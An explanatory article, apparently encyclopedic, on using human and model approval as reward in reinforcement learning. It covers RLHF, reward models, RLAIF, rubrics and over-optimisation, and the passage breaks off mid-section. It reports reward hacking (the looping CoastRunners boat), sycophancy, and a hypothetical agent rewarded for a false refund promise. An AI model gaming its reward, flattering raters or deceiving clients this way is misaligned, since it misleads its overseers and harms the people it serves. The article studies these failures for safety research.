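# Approval as a Reward Signal: Human Raters and Model Evaluators in Reinforcement Learning

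## What approval means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, called the reward, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the textbook cases, a short program computes the score from results, such as a point for a won game. But nobody knows how to write such a program for much of what people now want from AI systems, such as helpful answers or sensible plans. Developers can instead have someone judge the system's actions and use the judgment as the score. The judge, who may be a person, another AI model, or a person working with models, is called the overseer. Approval is the overseer's judgment of how good an action is, used as the reward.

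### Reward, return and discounting on a small task

In a simple example, a robot stands in a corridor. A coin worth 1 point is one step to its left, and a door worth 5 points is three steps to its right. Taking the coin or reaching the door ends the run.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary. The robot is the agent, the corridor is its environment, and each step is an action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is now usually a neural network, and it is what training changes. One run from start to finish is an episode, the points are rewards, and their total is the return. Murphy defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

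Most algorithms also discount, which means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ on successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, the door is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 from where the robot stands, against 1 for the coin, so the best policy is to go right. Below about γ = 0.45, the coin is worth more. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the door doesn't affect the robot's choice. RL researchers call an agent that learns this way myopic. Ordinary RL instead credits the first step to the right with the 5 points that arrive two steps later, which is how agents learn plans that no one showed them.

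The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given position if it keeps following a given policy. For the policy that always goes right, the value of the starting position is 4.05.

### Reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines reward hacking as an agent achieving a high reward in a way that its designer would not want if they understood it.

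OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

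DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behavior as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and in DeepMind's account they did so here. OpenAI describes the points as the game's own scoring. In both accounts the learning algorithm worked correctly, because circling was the better policy for the reward in use. A stronger algorithm would have learned to circle in the lagoon sooner.

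OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy, guessing that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems right in this case, since anyone watching could see the fire. Human feedback is less reassuring as a general remedy, because an agent that learns from approval can also exploit flaws in the rater's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that human ratings are an imperfect reward, and they give the example of sycophancy, in which language models that learn from people's ratings learn to tell users what they want to hear.

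### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that designers might build agents around approval from the start. His essay *Approval directed agents*, preserved on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a hypothetical human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

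Hugh's rating is hypothetical. In the simplest version, Arthur has a question-answering system predict the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Hugh doesn't have to be present, and one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs.

The drawback is that Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano replies that Hugh can be a far better rater than player. Hugh can (hypothetically) spend hours on each decision, with help from computers and assistants. He can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should explore next, so that the whole system plays better than Hugh does. And an early Arthur could help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

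An approval-directed agent may be preferable to one with a fixed goal mainly because goals are hard to take back. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might never correct the mistake, and it has a motive to hide problems from the people who would. When an approval-directed agent meets something unforeseen, it does whatever Hugh would approve of in that situation, which can include repairing its own design. Judging it is also easier. To check a very powerful agent's goal, someone would have to evaluate the entire future that the goal leads to, whereas Hugh can start with simple agents and small decisions.

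Christiano also expected approval to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will be lackadaisical, and someone will soon notice. This argument works well if Hugh is lazy, but much less well if he has a consistent blind spot, because an agent that searches for high ratings will tend to find the actions he overrates. Christiano recognized this problem and hoped that Arthur's internal reasoning steps could also follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur would never look for Hugh's mistakes. He said that probably the most important question to follow up was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent that way without it developing internal goals.

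Poorly chosen ratings can lead an agent to take a bad risk, as an example in the Arbital text shows. Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and the rest 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh should rate driving low because it is risky, even when he knows the bridge will hold, or make his ratings reflect the stakes. If he rated a safe crossing 1, stopping 0.9 and a collapse −100, driving would have an expected rating of −0.01, and Arthur would stop.

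Christiano defined Arthur as an agent that predicts a rating and acts on the prediction, but most agents now trained on approval work differently. RL only uses ratings to shape a policy, and a policy that earned high ratings in training does not necessarily seek approval in every other situation. Christiano compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction without making them reliable at maximising it. In 2014 he doubted that searching for highly rated policies could produce approval-directed agents at all, but he later came to think that it probably could.

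### Outcome reward, imitation and value

Outcome reward is computed from what happens after the agent acts, like the points in CoastRunners. Approval is a judgment of the action itself. A learning algorithm receives both as numbers, but treating approval as points to accumulate can keep the agent from finishing its task. Suppose a person trains the corridor robot by giving +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for steps back. An agent that maximises the undiscounted total will step back and forth forever, because reaching the door would end the praise.

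*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) named the positive circuits problem, in which an agent repeats behavior that earns positive reward instead of finishing its task. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 human trainers had given more positive than negative reward. Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' feedback to train agents at various discount factors on a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. At γ = 1, which means no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. The agents collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task, and the five that Knox and Stone inspected were going round in circuits. Because the trainers had originally taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and may have fitted their feedback to it, Knox and Stone also had people teach agents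 at the discount factor being tested. They concluded that tasks of this kind need heavy discounting. However, the problem depends partly on the episode ending at the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), far-sighted learning from human reward succeeded once simple tasks continued after the goal.

Another alternative is imitation, which trains the agent to do what the overseer would do. This is attractive because an agent that only does what the overseer would do won't devise plots that the overseer wouldn't. Christiano objects in Arbital's *Against mimicry* with the example of a robot learning to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as a human fails. By many natural measures of similarity, the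 robot therefore imitates the human best by failing every time, because the human never stacks slowly. An overseer who rated the results would easily prefer the slow tower. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation on safety grounds, rejecting six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk.

Approval is most like a value function, because both can account for future rewards. If an overseer could foresee everything and cared only about the reward, their approval of an action would equal its expected return, and an agent could act well by taking the highest-rated action without planning. TAMER, a method for learning from human trainers, picks the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores the future. As *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021)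 notes, this method assumes that the trainer has already taken future rewards into account, and it learns a bad policy from a trainer who hasn't.

Real people's approval doesn't match the value function either. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, by rating each step from −50 to 50. Participants first saw the dog behave badly, passably or well, and then every dog took the same passable route. The first step of that route received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it do passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it do well. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually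 does, so the same action can deserve praise early in training and criticism later.

A given reward and policy determine a single correct value function, which inherits every flaw in the reward. Approval, by contrast, can reflect things the reward leaves out, but it can also be mistaken.

### An email whose effect arrives a week later

Suppose an agent handles renewals for a software firm. A client is angry about an outage, and their contract lapses in a week. On Monday the agent can send either a plain email that explains the outage and offers a call, or one that promises a refund the firm hasn't authorised. Suppose 50% of such clients renew after the plain email and 70% renew after the promise.

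If the reward is 1 for a renewal by the following Monday, training favours the promise even though it is false, because the reward depends only on the renewal. The value function is also higher for the promise, at 0.7 against 0.5, because it predicts that same reward. The prediction depends on what the agent does for the rest of the week, so changing its follow-up messages would change the value of Monday's email even if the email stayed the same.

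Now suppose the account manager rates both drafts on Monday. She expects trouble over the refund, so she gives the plain email 0.7 and the one with the promise 0.1, and the agent learns that day to write the plain one. If she wrongly believes something about clients, for instance that they all hate phone calls, the agent learns that too, because its reward doesn't depend on whether clients renew. An agent that imitated her would write three lines to each client, as she does because she has forty of them, even though it could read the client's whole support history first. She might well approve a long, careful email that she would never have written herself.

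Suppose finally that she waits until the following Monday to rate, sees that the client who got the false promise has renewed, and gives that email 0.9. The rater and the email are the same as before, but her rating now rewards whatever produced the renewal.

### Who judges, and what the judge may look at

Anyone who trains on approval therefore has two choices to make, and the first is who judges. The email could go to a human rater, a prompted language model, a reward model (a network that predicts an overseer's scores from recorded judgments), or the account manager, assisted by a model that flags the unauthorised refund. These judges make different mistakes, and the agent will learn to exploit the mistakes its judge makes.

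The other choice is what the judge may look at: the email alone, the agent's reasons for it, a simulation of the client's reply, or the reply itself. An explanation from the agent may help the judge see the point of an action, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make hacking within a single action more likely. They expect that basing approval more on actual outcomes will generally raise measured reward and reduce safety. Their method, MONA, keeps real outcomes out of the forward-looking part of the approval and trains the agent myopically, to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks.

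While people can check an agent's work, neither choice is critical, because someone will eventually catch the false refund. Farquhar and colleagues use a Go match to show what happens when people can't check. In the second game between the program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An expert overseer scoring each move as it was played would have marked it down. Go has an exact definition of winning, so it was safe to trust the outcome over the experts' judgement. An agent that reorganises a company's accounts has no such definition of success. If it takes a baffling step, the overseer may be unable to tell whether the step is brilliant or exploits a gap in how the company measures success.

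## How a judgment becomes a training signal

The account manager's opinion of an email affects the agent only after it becomes a number and that number is used to change the weights of a neural network. Most current systems have several steps between the opinion and the weight change, and people take part in only some of them.

### The forms a judgment takes

A judgment can be a score. Some of Knox and Stone's trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, while participants in MacGlashan and colleagues' study trained a virtual dog by moving a slider. Scores are quick to give but hard to keep consistent. The account manager may score the same output 0.7 on Monday and 0.5 on a busy Friday, and a colleague may never go above 0.6.

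Comparisons avoid this problem, because the rater only has to pick the better of two answers. A ranking of several answers works the same way, since it contains a comparison for every pair. A rater can also label one step of a longer piece of work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reward models that learn from a label of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each reasoning step, a practice called process supervision. The label records whether the step is correct, which isn't always the same as whether it leads to the solution.

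A rubric is a checklist of criteria that a judge applies one at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways people can give feedback, such as corrections, advice about which action to take, and comments in ordinary language.

### From comparisons to scores

RL needs a number for each answer, but a comparison only gives an order. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

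P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula can't represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also doesn't distinguish hesitation from disagreement. A gap of 1 could mean that every rater picks A 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest never do.

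To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and swap its final layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs a single number. They then show it pairs of answers that raters have compared, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss

loss = −log P(the rater's choice)

Suppose the reward model currently scores the plain email 2 and the false promise 1. If the account manager prefers the plain email, the loss is 0.31, and if she prefers the promise, it is 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how much each judgment changes the gap between the two scores. It is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising judgment has more influence. The changes cancel out when 73 of every 100 judgments favour the plain email, so the reward model settles on scores that reproduce how often raters chose each answer.

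Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples to produce a starting policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for each prompt at once.

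The fitted reward model also had some success predicting the choices of people whose judgments it wasn't trained on. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by people in the group left out.

### Training the policy without drifting too far

In the last stage, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that compares the score with a prediction of what the policy would usually get. If the prediction was 1.2 and the answer scored 2, PPO changes the weights to make the words of that answer more likely, and if the answer scored 0.5, PPO makes them less likely.

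The 31,000 prompts for this stage came with no human labels. The contractors' rankings therefore influenced the policy only through the reward model, which could score the policy's answers without a contractor seeing them.

This matters because the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, optimising too hard made the reward model's scores anti-correlated with human preferences. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point:

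reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give that answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score is usually given at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word).

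With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), instead of always giving the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either email, and the emails score 2 and 1. At β = 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring email 73% of the time. Reducing β to 0.1 raises that to more than 99.99%, even though the scores are the same.

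However, the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true preferences. Policies at a given KL distance from the initial policy got the same gold score with or without the penalty. Its effect was like stopping training early, although according to the paper, this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

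### Letting a model make the judgment

Since the policy learns from a reward model, developers can also replace the people who supply the comparisons with a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and had it choose "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the model gave to each number, so a label might be 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. The order of the answers affected the model's choice, so they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing, which consistently brought its choices closer to people's.

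They then fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a policy on it, much as in RLHF. Human evaluators compared this policy's summaries with those from a policy trained on human labels, and preferred each policy's summaries half the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote, so it can become stale as the policy's answers change. In direct-RLAIF, a language model instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the language model gives each one, and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the average before rescaling is 7.5.

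When a small language model was the judge, evaluators preferred direct-RLAIF's summaries to the reward-model version's 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the policy before training. Evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time, so a judge doesn't have to be better at a task than the policy for its scores to be useful.

### Written principles and rubrics

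A model that judges answers needs a standard. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, that standard is a list of principles that people write, called a constitution. In the first of the two stages Lambert describes, a language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in light of a principle, such as whether the answer is truthful, and revises it. It may repeat this with other principles. Developers then train the model to produce the final versions.

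The second stage is a form of RLAIF. A model receives a prompt, two answers and one or more principles, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. These choices become training data for a reward model. Lee and colleagues note, however, that the reward model in the original work learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

Rubrics apply the same idea to individual prompts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. In the standard version, a judge gives the answer a score s on each criterion, each criterion has a weight w, and the reward is the weighted sum:

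reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

A rubric for the renewal email might give 5 points for making no unauthorised promises, 3 for explaining the outage and 2 for offering a call. The plain email gets all 10 points. If the email with the false promise also explains the outage and offers a call, it gets 5. But if the rubric left out the criterion about unauthorised promises, even a judge that applied it perfectly would give both emails 5.

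A model often writes the criteria. In one prompt that Lambert reproduces, the model receives a science question and a reference answer and must write 7 to 20 criteria. It must give essential, important and optional points a weight from 1 to 5, and common pitfalls a weight of −1 or −2. A judge then grades each of the policy's answers. A common training algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

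A policy can raise its total rubric score by learning whichever criteria are easiest for it, and the total doesn't show which ones those were. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Judging the answers cost about $12. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 between the first and third passes through the data, then declined. The largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, and the policy still failed some criteria about content and facts.

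*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts using a method from exam scoring instead of adding up points. The method estimates an answer's overall quality from its pattern of passes and fails, taking into account how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. With a policy of about 4 billion parameters, it scored 1.7 points higher than a GRPO baseline across four test sets, and between 2.8 and 5.6 points higher on the hard and very hard criteria in two of them.

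Grading every criterion of every answer takes a lot of computing, so developers have a reason to use small judges. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. A probe read the verdicts from the judge's internal activity, so the judge didn't have to write them out. The policy's score on a set of science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With a judge of 8 billion parameters that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

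### Where human judgment enters

In all of these procedures, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model scores the policy's answers, partly because models are cheaper and faster than people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Speed matters because RL needs a score for every answer the policy tries. The procedures differ in what people contribute before or after the scoring.

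| Procedure | What people contribute | What scores the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Comparisons, and the instructions raters follow | A reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| RLAIF | Instructions for the model that labels, and checks on its labels | A reward model fitted to a model's comparisons |
| Direct-RLAIF | Instructions for the model that scores | A language model |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, and some of the comparisons | A reward model fitted to human and model comparisons |
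| Rubric grading | Criteria, or instructions for writing them | A model that checks each criterion, and a rule for combining the verdicts |

Even in RLHF, people contribute more than the raters' judgment, because researchers also write the instructions that raters follow. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions. They prioritised helpfulness in the training data but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore reasonably prefer one answer for training and another for evaluation. The researchers describe the result as alignment to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

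People also act as auditors in RLAIF. Lee and colleagues compared their labelling model's choices under different instructions with existing human preferences, on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, and used the instructions that produced the best match. Human judgment therefore shaped the labelling, though people labelled none of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Choosing between human and AI feedback therefore means choosing where human judgment enters. If the account manager compares emails, she can react to a problem that nobody anticipated, such as a refund the firm can't pay, but she can compare only a limited number. If she writes a principle or a rubric, it applies to every email the agent writes, but she has to think of the problem in advance. If she audits the evaluator, she can catch a missing criterion, but only if her sample includes an email where it matters.

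### Feedback as a judgment of improvement

People can also train a policy more directly. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which fits a model to the trainer's signals and treats each signal as a label on what the agent just did.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't need a model of the trainer. In many RL algorithms, the size and direction of an update depend on an estimate of the action's advantage over what the policy usually does. COACH puts the trainer's feedback in place of that estimate:

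change in weights = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in situation s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. In the version for neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), f can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it sets the direction of learning but gives little information about how good the action was. Both versions must also allow for the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and they matched each feedback signal to the action the robot had taken six decisions earlier.

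The advantage of an action falls as the policy improves. Suppose an agent can write a poor, decent or excellent email, with expected returns of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent always writes the poor email, the decent one has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once it always writes the decent email, that advantage is 0, and the trainer can stop commenting. Once it always writes the excellent email, the decent one has an advantage of −1. An agent that treated the early praise as a permanent reward would keep valuing the decent email even after learning to write a better one.

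Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards in this way, but they hadn't tested it. The dog experiment supports their suspicion, but its ratings match advantage less closely. If people were rating advantage, those who had already seen the dog take the passable route would have rated its first step near 0, because the dog was doing no better or worse than usual. Their average rating was clearly negative. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the route they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

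The usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons of short clips of behaviour assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. Suppose each step costs a robot 1 point. In one clip it takes two steps towards its goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual assumption predicts an even split. But the first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Putting that difference into the logistic formula gives a 98% chance that a rater prefers the first clip.

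Knox and colleagues ran experiments with human raters on a grid-based task and found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the rating interface can influence which they judge.

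If raters do judge decisions, then a so-called reward model actually estimates an advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when an agent adds up these estimates. Measured against the best possible policy, the advantage of the best action is always 0 and that of any other action is negative. Adding up perfect estimates is therefore harmless, because no route can total more than 0. But if the estimates are imperfect, a loop may have a positive total, and the agent can gain by going round it, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. A simpler approach is to take the action with the highest estimate at each step, as TAMER does.

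Knox and Stone point out that an agent that considers only immediate approval can learn which actions its trainer likes, but the trainer can't give it a goal and let it work out how to get there. The trainer has to guide it action by action, and the agent is less able to find a solution that the trainer doesn't already know.

The distinction between rewards and advantages also matters for chatbots. RLHF usually treats each reply as a complete episode, even in the middle of a long conversation, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the scores were ordinary rewards, this would ignore everything the reply led to later. Knox and colleagues observe that the problem disappears if the scores are advantages, because the rater's judgment of a reply then includes its expected effect on the rest of the conversation. This depends on how far ahead the rater looked. If raters consider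 only whether a reply sounds good, training will favor replies that sound good, regardless of their later effects.

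## How the quality of approval limits what training can enforce

Training can favour one behaviour over another only if the two receive different scores. If the account manager gives the plain email and the false promise the same score, her scores cannot teach the agent to be honest, however long it trains. If she scores the false promise slightly higher, the agent will learn to make it.

How much a slight difference matters depends on the strength of the optimisation. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy changes the odds between a good answer and a bad one as follows:

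new odds of the good answer = starting odds × exp((r_good − r_bad)/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the good answer. Suppose the good answer is the plain email, the bad one is the false promise, and β is 0.1.

| Raters choose the plain email | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Plain emails after training, from 50% | Plain emails after training, from 10% |
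|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 58 | 98% | 87% |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 45% of the time | −0.20 | 0.13 | 12% | 1.5% |

A modest majority of raters against the false promise is enough to nearly eliminate it, while a small majority in favour makes it the norm. With β = 1, a policy that started at 50% would end at 60%, 50% or 45%, matching the raters. Stronger optimisation exaggerates the raters' leanings, including their mistakes.

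### Random error, systematic error and blindness

Random error shrinks the gap between the scores. Suppose every rater knows that the refund promise is false, but they are so rushed that they pick at random in 80% of comparisons. The plain email wins the other 20% and half of the random picks, for a total of 60%, which is enough to produce the top row of the table. Guessing alone can't push the figure below 50%, so it can't reverse the expected preference. It mostly increases the number of comparisons needed. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split takes about 100 comparisons, while a 51% preference takes about 10,000.

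Systematic error is worse because it can lead most raters to prefer the wrong answer. If the raters don't know the firm's refund policy, the promise may look generous, and 55% of them may choose it. Collecting more comparisons then makes the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher. Sycophancy can arise this way, and language models used as judges also have consistent biases.

Raters can't directly favour or penalise behaviour they don't see. If two emails differ only in a refund promise inside an attachment that no rater opens, raters choose each email half the time, and training leaves the policy's original habit unchanged. That is harmless if the original policy was honest. But the habit stays unchanged only if the hidden behaviour has no visible effects. If promising a refund lets the agent write a more cheerful email, raters will reward the cheerfulness, and the promise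 will become more common too.

A reward model can also miss something that raters would have noticed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the paired conversations in popular preference datasets often differ only in the last turn, so a reward model trained on them learns little about whether an assistant stays consistent from one turn to the next. They added 31,000 simulated pairs, in which one assistant received worse instructions at every turn, to about 73,000 ordinary pairs. They then used a reward model trained on the combined data to pick the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the resulting conversations to those picked by a reward model trained without the extra data, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the simulated conversations,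 so part of the improvement may be a closer match to the kind of conversation it rates highly.

### Over-optimisation

In the email example, the score gap stayed fixed. In practice, the policy's answers change during training, and a reward model that scored the early answers accurately may score later ones inaccurately if they are unlike anything in its training data. Eventually a higher score no longer indicates a better answer. Training past that point is called over-optimisation.

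By 2022 researchers had often seen this happen but had rarely measured it, because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

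They did this with RL and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Under either method, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

RL: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how fast answers improve at first, and b sets how fast errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, so optimizing past the peak can erase the entire gain. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

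Random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise. If quality and noise vary equally, each extra proxy point brings only half a point of real improvement on average, but average quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

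Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In the RL runs, a was about the same for every size of proxy, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

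A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so size mattered less than one might expect. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers tried just two sizes and neither policy could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

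The experiment also leaves out the judge's own mistakes. It measures how far a reward model departs from the judge it imitates, and treats the judge as right by definition. If human raters prefer the false promise, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will still teach the agent to make it.

Later work has mostly confirmed the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human answers in the dataset. The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve, so dropping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

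Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b change with the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the main revision, a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results when they tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. But their gold judge was still a model, so the law doesn't measure the effect of human error either.

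### What a policy learns from a preference reward model

Experiments on real preference data show what over-optimised answers look like. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks. In the first, it replied to patients as a counsellor, and a reward model based on clinical psychologists' annotations scored the replies. In the second, it wrote short stories, and a reward model fitted to human preferences scored them. They used a separate benchmark for each task to estimate true quality.

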